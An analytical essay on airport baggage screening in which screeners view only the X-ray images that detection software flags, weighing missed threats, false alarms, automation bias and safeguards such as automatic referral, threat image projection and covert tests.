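Evidence from baggage screening itself shows that software misses threats. An older standard of EDS has published hit rates of 75 to 90 per cent, so it misses at least one threat in ten. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide newer evidence in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They collected 33,819 X-ray images from the checkpoints of a hub airport, along with the decisions of more than 100 screeners there, and ran a detection network on the same images. A security expert then judged which decisions were right.

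The network found 96.1 per cent of the prohibited items, and the screeners found 90.3 per cent. But the network also flagged 19.7 per cent of the harmless bags, while the screeners rejected 4.9 per cent, so its higher hit rate does not prove that it was better at telling harmless bags from those with prohibited items. Most of the prohibited items were power banks. The screeners had also stopped 144 bags for rarer items, such as knives, tools and alcohol, but the network's alarms all fell into five common categories. A system can therefore have a high overall hit rate but a poor one for the items that matter most.

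The seriousness of the misses depends on the software. A system that found 99 per cent of threats would let one in a hundred through. A current product may detect some items that reliably, but the official results are secret.

In alarm-only viewing, by definition, nobody looks at the images of cleared bags. A cleared bag may still get a random search, and a screener may by luck see the image of a bag with a missed threat, for example when the software overlooks a knife but flags a harmless umbrella in the same bag. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, this might happen to about one in ten of the bags with a missed threat. However, Huegli and colleagues showed in 2025 that professional screeners found fewer knives when an alarm marked the wrong object, so the screener may check the umbrella and overlook the knife.

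How many alarms are false depends on what the software looks for. Nearly all alarms for bombs and guns are false, because real ones are so rare. In the Chinese study, however, about a quarter of all bags contained something prohibited, and 63 per cent of the network's alarms were right. A screener at such a checkpoint would learn that alarms for power banks deserve attention and, if the display shows the category, that alarms for guns are almost always wrong. No experiment described here tested whether trust in one kind of alarm carries over to another.

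### Do false alarms make screeners dismiss true ones?

The evidence for the cry-wolf effect also comes from professional screeners, but it is not conclusive. In the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues, screeners accepted a smaller share of alarms when a smaller share of them were true, which could reflect good judgement as well as distrust.

In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms with electronics in trays, while the unaided group missed more than 46 per cent of the bombs in trays. If the bombs that set off alarms were about as hard to see as the rest, the alarms helped screeners find them, but much less than they could have.

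The same was true of easier items in the Chinese study. Its screeners had cleared 840 of the 8,288 prohibited items that the network found, about 10 per cent. The network's alarms could not have influenced them, because the researchers ran the network on the images afterwards. Screeners who saw only alarmed bags would thus dismiss some true alarms even if they never became cynical about alarms.

The effect may still be stronger at a real checkpoint. About a quarter of the alarms in the 2022 experiment were true, compared with one in 11,000 in the million-bag example. ICAO warns mainly of the opposite error, since people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation and may rely too much on the box it draws. A screener who views only alarmed images loses time by accepting too many alarms, but lets a threat through by dismissing a true one.

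### Does the skill of searching fade?

The claim that screeners lose their search skill has the weakest support from baggage screening. It comes from Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators. ICAO cites her paper and sensibly advises employers to maintain skills that staff do not need day to day, such as those for emergencies, but this advice is not evidence that screeners lose their search skill.

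A researcher could measure the loss fairly easily by testing screeners on unmarked images before their airport introduced alarm-only viewing and again a year later. A similar group that stayed with assisted viewing would take the same tests. If the first group got worse and the second did not, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

Loss of search skill would not affect the bags that the software clears on an ordinary day, because nobody searches those images. It could matter during breakdowns, or when the software marks the wrong place in an image and the screener has to keep searching the rest of it.

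The argument does not need all five claims. If software misses threats and nobody looks at the bags it clears, the screener cannot catch those threats, however skilled and attentive. The claims about false alarms concern additional threats, which the software finds but the screener then misses. The claim about skill concerns the airport's fallback.

### The case for alarm-only viewing

Supporters can reply that screeners will do better with fewer images to view. In the million-bag example, viewing every image for six seconds takes about 1,667 hours. In that time, the same staff could spend a minute on each of the 100,008 images with an alarm. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, novices missed fewer threats with ten seconds per image than with five, so some extra time probably helps.

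But airports usually introduce alarm-only viewing to save staff or move passengers faster, and time saved for those purposes can't also be spent on careful viewing. Huang and colleagues estimated that alarm-only viewing would cut total inspection time from 11,928 to 4,734 minutes. They assumed that screeners would still take about 21 seconds per image, so none of the saved time would go to longer viewing.

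Another reply is that threats are more common among the images that screeners still see. In the million-bag example, ten bags in a million contain a threat, compared with nine in 100,008 among the alarmed bags, which is about nine times the share. When threats are very rare, the increase is roughly

$$\frac{H_m}{F_m},$$

where $F_m$ is the software's false alarm rate. Software with the same hit rate and only 5 per cent false alarms would make threats about 18 times as common.

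Seeing only alarmed bags should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but it is unclear by how much, because one threat in 11,000 images is still far rarer than in the experiments, where the lowest share was about one in a hundred. A screener would hardly notice the difference between seeing a real threat every few decades and seeing one every few years.

Threat image projection probably matters more. If an airport inserted fictional threats into 2 per cent of the alarmed images, the screener would see about 2,000 of them for every nine real threats. An airport can also do this under assisted viewing, so it is not an advantage of alarm-only viewing.

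The strongest reply is that screeners without software also miss many threats. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, checkpoint staff found 79 per cent of the prohibited items in bags. Alarm-only viewing finds more threats than an unaided screener with hit rate $H_h$ if

$$H_m C > H_h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad C > \frac{H_h}{H_m}.$$

If a screener working alone detects 79 per cent of threats and the software detects 90 per cent, screeners who see only alarmed bags would have to accept at least 88 per cent of true alarms to match the screener working alone. With software at 96 per cent, 82 per cent would be enough. Screeners could reach these rates for objects they recognise easily, but the rates are far above the 58 and 46 per cent in the 2022 experiment.

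The inequality also shows that screeners have to be better at judging marked images than at searching unmarked ones. If they were no better, alarm-only viewing would always find fewer threats than the unaided screener, because the software would clear some bags containing threats the screener could have found. The case for alarm-only viewing therefore depends on whether the alarm and the extra time improve the screener's judgement.

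Even if they do, an unaided screener is a low standard for an airport that already owns the software, because the airport could also use assisted viewing or automatic referral.

### Five designs, one set of figures

In the 2022 experiment, the aid marked 75 per cent of the bombs. As a rough estimate, screeners who saw only marked images and could cancel the alarm would find 43.5 per cent of the bombs when electronics are in trays ($0.75 \times 0.58$) and 34.5 per cent when electronics are in bags ($0.75 \times 0.46$). If every marked bag went straight to search, the searchers would receive all 75 per cent.

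The table also includes needless searches, calculated from the screeners' decisions on the 336 harmless images. The aid marked 34 of those images, or 10 per cent. All the figures rest on the assumption that the final search finds every bomb.

| Design | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags | Harmless bags searched, trays | Harmless bags searched, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-only viewing | 43.5% | 34.5% | 1% | 1% |
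| Assisted viewing | 53.5% | 39% | 9% | 4% |
| Full automation | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Automatic referral, screener views the other images | 85% | 79.5% | 18% | 13% |

The unaided group is missing because the paper gives its hit rate only in a graph. When electronics were in trays, the unaided group found fewer bombs than the group with assisted viewing, but we can't tell from these figures whether it found fewer than a group with alarm-only viewing would.

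Of the four designs in the table, alarm-only viewing finds the fewest bombs but also causes by far the fewest searches. An airport could also reduce searches without any screener by raising the software's threshold, so the comparison with full automation is partly a comparison of two thresholds. If the bell curves for bombs and harmless bags had equal width, software with these rates would still find about 39 per cent of the bombs in trays when it flagged as few harmless bags as alarm-only viewing does. The screeners would add only four or five percentage points. If the curve for bombs were wider, with an $s$ of 0.6, the software alone would find about 54 per cent, and the screeners would make the result worse.

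The assumption that search finds everything matters less than it seems. Rejected bags are also searched under alarm-only viewing, so poor searching lowers detection under both arrangements. Automatic referral still finds more bombs unless searchers do much worse when they have more bags to open. With trays, they would have about eight times as many marked bags to search, most of them harmless, and might begin to hurry. But even if they found every bomb under alarm-only viewing, they would have to miss more than 42 per cent under automatic referral before it found fewer bombs.

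Huegli and colleagues recommend a version of the design in the last row. They want every bag with an explosives alarm to go to secondary search, because the aid was better than the screeners at finding these bombs. They also want screeners to keep inspecting all images carefully, because current systems miss some bombs that a person can detect.

Applying these rates to real alarm-only viewing is an assumption, because the screeners in the experiment saw every image. Screeners who saw only marked images might examine them more closely and accept more true alarms, or they might accept fewer because true alarms would be thousands of times rarer than in the experiment.

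The bombs were also unusually hard to recognise. Hiding the images without alarms loses the most detections when screeners are good at finding bombs themselves. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the bombs were easier to recognise, and screeners with assisted viewing detected at least 90 per cent of them. Alarm-only viewing could have found at most the 75 per cent that the aid marked.

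### Both must flag, or either may flag

Under alarm-only viewing, a bag goes to search only if the software flags it and the screener agrees, so both must flag it. When alarmed bags go straight to search and a screener views the rest, it is enough if either flags it. Suppose that the software finds 90 per cent of threats and the screener 80 per cent, and that their misses are independent. The two hit rates are then

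$$H_{\text{both}} = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%, \qquad H_{\text{either}} = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 98\%.$$

The same rule applies to false alarms. If the software and the screener each independently flag 10 per cent of harmless bags, 1 per cent of those bags are searched when both must flag a bag, and 19 per cent when either flag is enough. With the same software and screeners, an airport can therefore have very few searches or very few misses, but not both.

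Huang and colleagues compared these two rules on their airport images. They call alarm-only viewing "Clear-priority", because the machine's decision to clear a bag is final, and the other rule "Reject-priority". They combined decisions that the screeners and the network had made separately, so nobody actually worked under either rule. Their counts give the following results:

| Who has to flag the bag | Prohibited items found | Harmless bags flagged |
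|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Network alone | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 1.9% |
| Either | 100% | 22.6% |

The paper reports 96.1 per cent for alarm-only viewing, but that figure counts all 8,288 items that the network found as rejected by both the network and the screeners. The paper's own breakdown shows that both rejected only 7,448 of them, and the screeners cleared the other 840. The correct result is 7,448 of 8,627, or 86.3 per cent. Alarm-only viewing therefore found fewer items than the screeners alone, although the paper presents it as an improvement. The screeners had found 339 items that the network missed, and they would not have seen those images under alarm-only viewing.

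Alarm-only viewing reduced the number of images for human review by 61 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the "either" rule. The researchers still recommend the "either" rule for air passengers and other settings with strict security requirements. They consider alarm-only viewing better suited to parcels and crowded metro stations, but warn that it could make screeners less vigilant and leave rare items undetected.

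### Shared blind spots

The 100 per cent hit rate for the "either" rule is not credible, because the breakdown has no category for items that both the screeners and the network missed. The rule finds everything that at least one of them found, so its hit rate has to be 100 per cent if joint misses are left out.

If their misses were independent, the number of joint misses could be estimated from the other counts. Among the 7,787 items that the screeners found, the network missed 339, or 4.4 per cent. If it missed the same share of the items that the screeners overlooked, the 840 it found there would be 95.6 per cent of the total, which leaves about 38 that both missed:

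$$\frac{339 \times 840}{7{,}448} \approx 38.$$

With 38 joint misses, the "either" rule would still find 99.6 per cent. But the true number of joint misses could be much higher, because the screener's misses are unlikely to be independent of the software's. In a crowded bag, overlapping objects can hide an item from both, since they examine the same image. Both also have trouble with items they have rarely seen. People also label the training images, so an object they overlook can enter the training data as harmless background.

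An average can hide this dependence. In a hypothetical set of 100 threats, 80 are easy to see and 20 are hard. The software misses 2 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones, and the screener misses 8 and 12. Their overall hit rates are 90 and 80 per cent, as before. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss about 5 threats, mostly hard ones:

$$80 \times \frac{2}{80} \times \frac{8}{80} + 20 \times \frac{8}{20} \times \frac{12}{20} = 0.2 + 4.8 = 5.$$

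Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted only 2.

| | Overall misses independent | Hard images trouble both |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed by both | 2 | 5 |
| Hit rate if either may flag | 98% | 95% |
| Hit rate if both must flag | 72% | 75% |

When the screener and the software tend to miss the same threats, the "either" rule detects fewer threats because the screener catches less of what the software missed. The "both" rule detects slightly more, because the screener can recognise most of the threats that the software finds. If the screener misses everything the software misses, showing the screener only alarmed bags loses no detections.

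Screeners and software are probably well short of that extreme. Fatigue and haste can make a screener miss an obvious threat, but they don't affect software. A screener may recognise an object that the network was not trained to detect. In the Chinese study, screeners and software each found hundreds of items that the other missed, although most were everyday objects.

An airport cannot work out from two separate hit rates how often the software and screeners detect the same threats. It has to stage threats, run the software on them and have screeners judge the same images without seeing its alarms. The threats that screeners find and the software misses are the ones that would go undetected if screeners saw only alarmed bags, so the loss is small if screeners find hardly any of them.

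## Ways to keep the human check effective

The human check can fail in ways that need different remedies. A screener can dismiss a true alarm or barely look at an image that has no alarm. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody sees the images without alarms, and screeners who have gone a year without searching such an image may struggle when the software breaks down.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Support | Main cost |
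|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic referral | Screeners dismiss true alarms | Experiments with professional screeners | Many more bag searches |
| Viewing a random sample of cleared bags | Nobody sees what the machine misses | Calculation | Viewing time, some needless searches |
| Second review by software | Screeners clear prohibited items | Calculation from real airport decisions | A second look at disputed images |
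| Threat image projection | Screeners hardly ever see a threat | Airport records, without a control group | Upkeep of the image library |
| Covert tests and planted items | Nobody knows what gets through | Long use at airports, basic statistics | Testers' time |
| Breaks | Fatigue | Legal rule, general research on vigilance | Half as many screeners again |
| Practice without the machine | Loss of search skill | Recommendation | Training hours |
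| Telling staff to stay alert | Complacency | Recommendation, with discouraging evidence | Very little |

### Sending every alarmed bag to search

Automatic referral prevents screeners from cancelling true alarms. Hättenschwiler and colleagues tested it with professional screeners and found it improved detection. Huegli and colleagues recommended it after their 2022 experiment but did not test it, so the high hit rates given for automatic referral in that experiment are calculations.

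The drawback is the extra searching. At the 9 per cent false alarm rate of the 2022 experiment, a million bags would cause about 90,000 needless searches, or 4,500 hours of work at three minutes each. A lane that scanned 300 bags an hour would produce 27 such searches, which would take 81 minutes, so a single searcher would fall further behind every hour.

The screener also rejects some bags for which the machine raised no alarm. If this happened as often as it did with trays in the experiment, the lane would search about 52 harmless bags an hour and need three searchers. Assisted viewing would lead to about half as many searches.

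Huang and colleagues give figures for 33,819 images from a real airport. Automatic referral (their "reject-priority" rule) would have sent 14,324 bags, or 42 per cent, to search. The screeners alone had rejected 9,011, and alarm-only viewing ("clear-priority") would have rejected 7,927.

The paper estimates that reject-priority would save 4,600 minutes of inspection time because screeners view fewer images. This estimate excludes the 5,313 additional searches, which at three minutes each would take almost 16,000 minutes, more than three times the saving. The searches would also uncover 840 prohibited items that the screeners had cleared, though most would probably be power banks and other everyday objects.

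Whether extra searches slow the whole checkpoint depends on where the queue forms. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes a simulation in which Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger varied the machine's false alarm rate, the screeners' experience and how long trace detection took. They simulated 192 combinations for 200 hours each, which would have taken about six years at a real checkpoint. The newsletter reports that they could recommend ways to add explosives detection without slowing the checkpoint, but it gives no throughput figures.

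According to Huegli and colleagues in 2025, some countries prefer to have screeners resolve alarms on screen because false alarm rates of 6 to 20 per cent can make checkpoints less efficient. The National Academies' *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* warns that searching suitcases by hand after false alarms adds a great deal to the cost of screening hold baggage in the US. It also mentions a TSA protocol for resolving alarms on screen.

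In the 2025 experiment, screeners overlooked more knives when an alarm marked the wrong object. Automatic referral solves this problem only if somebody searches the whole bag. Testing only the object that the software marked could save time, but searchers would then miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

### Looking again at cleared bags

Under alarm-only viewing, an airport could still show screeners a random sample of the images the software cleared. Screeners would find almost no real threats this way, so the sample is a weaker check on the software than it seems.

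In the million-bag example, the software clears 899,992 bags, one of which contains a threat. Suppose a screener views 1 per cent of them. That is about 9,000 images, or 15 hours of viewing at six seconds each. The chance that the sample includes the threat is one in a hundred, and the screener might find it 79 per cent of the time. The expected number of threats found per million bags is then

$$1 \times 0.01 \times 0.79 = 0.0079.$$

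The airport would find one threat in every 127 million bags, after about 1,900 hours of viewing.

The sample would not reveal a bad machine either. Suppose the software's hit rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent, so that it missed five threats per million bags instead of one. After ten million bags, the chance that the sample had turned up no threats would be about 92 per cent at the higher hit rate and 67 per cent at the lower one.

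Planted test items make it much faster to tell a good machine from a bad one because the tester knows where the threats are. Out of 30 planted items, the good machine would miss three on average and the bad one 15. An airport therefore has to use planted items to measure how often its machine misses threats.

Sampling works better for prohibited items that passengers often carry. Huang and colleagues' screeners found 339 such items in the 20,579 bags that the network had cleared, or about one in 61. A random sample of 1,000 cleared bags would have turned up about 16, enough for a rough estimate of how often the software misses common items. Viewing a sample also gives screeners practice with unmarked images and gives developers some of the labels they lose when screeners view only the bags that set off an alarm.

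A second review after screening, known in China as "quality control", is meant to catch what the screener missed. The software checks the images a screener has cleared, and a second person looks at those it flags. Huang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their counts show roughly how it would work. The screeners cleared 24,808 bags. The network flagged 5,313 of these, and about one in six of the flagged bags contained a prohibited item. At 21 seconds per image, the second look would take about 31 hours, compared with almost 200 hours for the first viewing of all the images.

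The second reviewer would not find all 840 items, because one trained person had already missed each of them. With bombs or guns, true alarms would be thousands of times rarer, and the reviewer might start to dismiss them too. The review also has to finish before the passenger picks up the bag. The network takes about a tenth of a second per image, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a person.

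Under alarm-only viewing, running the same software again would be pointless because it would clear the same images. A second program from another maker might catch some of the threats the first one missed, if it fails on different images.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection addresses the rarity of real threats. It also gives screeners feedback, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. If a screener doesn't react to a projected threat in time, a message reports the miss. Messages also appear after hits and when a screener reports a threat in an image without a projection.

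Huegli and colleagues (2022) report that threat image projection and covert tests together raise the share of images with a threat to about 2 to 4 per cent. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that many countries require projection and that it is also used to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

It is less clear how much projection improves detection. In *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, Wang, Megherbi and Breckon call it highly effective for improving vigilance, but their paper is about how to produce the images. Hit rates rose in Buser and colleagues' airport records, but this is weak evidence because there was no comparison group without projection and the screeners may have learned to recognise the stored images.

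Screeners may learn to recognise the projected threat images if the library is small. One rule requires a library of at least 1,000 images of 250 objects, and the airport must replace at least 100 images a year. A screener who views 1,000 bags a shift, with projections in 3 per cent of them, sees 1,000 projections in about 33 shifts. Some projections also look artificial. About one in six images in a set from one international airport had visible flaws, although these had only a small effect on detection.

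CT makes threat image projection harder because the software has to place the threat plausibly in a three-dimensional volume. Airports also need a library that works with their equipment. The UK government publishes a list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), and extended the list to cover hold baggage in April 2026.

Under assisted viewing, an airport can project some threats with an alarm and others without. Threats with an alarm test how often screeners accept true alarms, and threats without one test how well they search unmarked images. A low detection rate for threats without an alarm would be a warning sign of complacency, though screeners would miss some of these even without automation.

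Alarm-only viewing makes the second test impossible because the screener sees only images with an alarm, so a projected threat must come with one too. Testing with projected threats then measures $C$, the share of true alarms that the screener accepts, but not $H_m$, the share of threats that the software finds.

Screeners' scores on projected threats can greatly overstate the checkpoint's detection rate because they leave out real threats that the software misses. Suppose screeners catch 90 per cent of projected threats and the same share of real threats that the software flags. If the software finds 90 per cent of real threats, the combined detection rate is 81 per cent. If it finds only 50 per cent, the combined rate is 45 per cent, but the projection score is still 90 per cent.

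Projection is still worth having when screeners view only alarmed images, because dismissed alarms are a problem there. If 2 per cent of those images contain a projected threat, screeners regularly see an alarm that deserves attention. This might reduce the cry-wolf effect, but it's uncertain by how much. In the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues, 30 to 50 per cent of alarms were true, a far higher share than 2 per cent.

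Maguire and Dunn evaluated this use of the method in hold baggage screening for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used the CTX 5000, a CT scanner that detects explosives automatically. Its screeners must tell genuine threats from harmless bags that set off the alarm, and projection with an alarm can test that skill.

Screeners of hold baggage often work away from the passengers, so the system can show them images of entire fictional bags. Some of these bags are harmless, which lets the airport record false alarms as well as hits. Screeners at an ordinary cabin lane would notice that an image did not match the bag in front of them, but remote screeners of cabin bags could take the same kind of test.

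### Covert tests and planted items

A covert test covers the scanner, the software, the screener and the search, so it is the best single measure of whether the whole checkpoint works, provided the testers record where each item got through.

Suppose an airport under alarm-only viewing carries out 200 such tests:

| Stage | Items reaching it | Items passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 200 | 180 | 90% |
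| Screener accepts the alarm | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Searcher finds the item | 162 | 154 | 95% |

The checkpoint finds 77 per cent of the items. The software misses 20 items, the screener another 18 and the searcher another eight. More screener training could recover at most the screener's 18, and threat image projection would show only the screener's misses.

Covert tests are expensive, so airports carry out few of them. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues recorded about a thousand projections for every covert test with an item in a bag. Testing the software alone can be much cheaper. Staff can run planted items through a closed lane at night because software, unlike a screener, performs the same in announced and unannounced tests.

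Before purchase, official US tests check that explosives detection machines meet minimum detection rates, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that these tests do not cover the people who resolve the alarms. The National Academies recommended that TSA collect field data and calculate statistically valid detection and false alarm rates for its CT scanners.

The people who carry out such tests need training too. The Republic of Korea's *Enhancing Aviation Security Inspector Competency in Security Equipment* (2025) describes a training programme for government inspectors, which began in September 2025. Its 30-hour advanced course teaches inspectors with more than three years' experience to calculate the detection and false alarm rates of AI X-ray systems, design tests with standard imitation threats and analyse cases in which the software failed. The paper gives no results for the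 programme.

### Limits on viewing time

Under European rules, screeners should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes without viewing any. An airport therefore needs three screeners to keep two monitors in constant use. Screeners can do other work between sessions, which reduces the cost of the extra staff.

The limit addresses fatigue. General research on vigilance supports breaks, but sources disagree about when performance starts to drop. Faviero cites ten minutes for screeners, while Bainbridge gives about half an hour for people who watch for rare events. Huegli and colleagues applied the limit in their 2022 and 2025 experiments, so the results cannot show what would happen without it. But breaks are not enough, since screeners in the 2022 experiment had one halfway through and still dismissed about half of the true alarms.

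The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. A screener who sees only the images that triggered an alarm on a single lane might spend most of a shift waiting, and the limit might not apply. Waiting is also tiring, so an airport should probably rotate these screeners anyway. A central room that collects these images from many lanes would restore the steady flow, and the limit would apply again.

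Many airports also set a maximum time per image, often 15 seconds. This keeps the belt moving, but a tight limit can make people miss more threats, as Rieger and colleagues found with novices.

### Practice for the day the machine fails

Screeners who see only images the software has flagged need to practise searching unmarked ones, because they will have to do so if the software fails. ICAO recommends keeping up such skills and training staff in breakdown procedures and in switching between old and new equipment, such as scanners that produce flat images and those that produce three-dimensional ones.

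Simulator practice is the obvious method, and many airports already have the equipment. In CASRA's 2018 newsletter, an official at Munich Airport says screeners must complete at least 20 hours of computer-based training a year, with at least one hour every month. For the airport's 1,500 passenger screeners, that is at least 30,000 hours a year. CASRA developed the training program, so its newsletter is not an independent source on how well the program works. An airport could use part of such training for images without alarms at little extra cost.

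New screeners may most need safeguards against relying too much on the machine. Huang and colleagues worry that novices who rely on it will learn less, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Having new staff pass a test without the software before they work with it would be a sensible precaution.

Airports need enough screeners, as well as skilled ones, to cope when the detection software fails. In a hold baggage system that handles 1,800 bags an hour, one screener can normally view each hour's flagged images in 18 minutes. If the software fails and every image has to be viewed, the same hour's bags would take one screener three hours. Keeping up would require at least five screeners, allowing for required breaks. An airport that has only enough staff to view the flagged images would have to slow down, bring in people from elsewhere or search more bags by hand.

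### What ICAO and the PARAS guide recommend

ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (August 2025), a short guide for authorities and screening organisations, mainly advises redesigning the job when the technology changes. Before introducing a system, an airport should establish which decisions the machine and the screener will each make, which limitations the screener will have to compensate for, and whether the work will become harder.

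A sample training module for EDS and APIDS covers what the software can and cannot detect, false alarms, what the boxes mean, how threat image projection will work, and the danger of relying too much on the box. Trainees practise first away from the checkpoint and then on the job. After an incident, investigators should look at workload, interruptions, unclear instructions and management as well as at "complacent staff", rather than just blaming the screener. They still need evidence before describing staff as complacent.

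*AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026) covers cameras, access control and cybersecurity as well as baggage. The US Federal Aviation Administration funds the research programme that produced this guidebook, PARAS 0064. The researchers contacted sixteen airports and other organisations, and nine took part.

The guidebook separates a "human in the loop", who reviews an output before anyone acts on it, from "human oversight", which covers a system's whole life. Oversight includes clear limits on who decides what, a way to escalate doubts, and records of who was responsible. Without these, the person nominally responsible can be disengaged.

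Holden and colleagues warn of performance drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as its surroundings or data change. They recommend recording the system's performance when it enters service and comparing later results with that baseline, so that an airport can tell whether the operator or the software has changed. They also recommend regular audits, tests by "red teams" who imitate attackers, and formal reports to the vendor about faults. If operators view only the images that trigger an alarm, airports cannot measure detection from daily traffic and would have to use planted items.

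Requiring a person to confirm an alarm does not necessarily make the checkpoint safer. In one of the guidebook's examples, a security officer has to confirm an APIDS alarm on screen before anyone searches the bag. But in the 2022 experiment on explosives, screeners dismissed 42 to 54 per cent of true alarms at this step. The bombs were hard to recognise, and officers would probably do better with guns.

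Both documents recommend measures without testing whether they improve detection. Some of the advice, such as planning for breakdowns, hardly needs an experiment, but the advice about attention does need one.

### Does telling staff to stay alert help?

ICAO tells employers to encourage "situational awareness and curiosity", and its training module asks screeners to "remain curious". The available evidence on this inexpensive approach is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

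Experiments with screeners support the same conclusion. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, participants knew the aid's error rates and had practised with it, but they still cleared most of the bombs it missed. In a 2025 experiment, participants were told in advance that an alarm could mark a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. They also practised on 66 images with feedback, but misplaced alarms still made them miss more knives.

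Neither experiment had a group that received no warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. They clearly did not solve the problem.

Instructions can work when they tell screeners what to do. In the study by Sterchi and colleagues, most screeners became stricter when told to clear only bags in which they recognised every object as harmless. They found more prohibited items but also raised many more false alarms. About a third of the group hardly changed their behaviour.

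Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half of them are true. At every checkpoint, fewer than half of the alarms for bombs and guns are true. The clearest instruction would be to search every bag that sets off an explosives alarm. A screener could still break that rule when the queue is long, so airports should have the conveyor divert these bags automatically.
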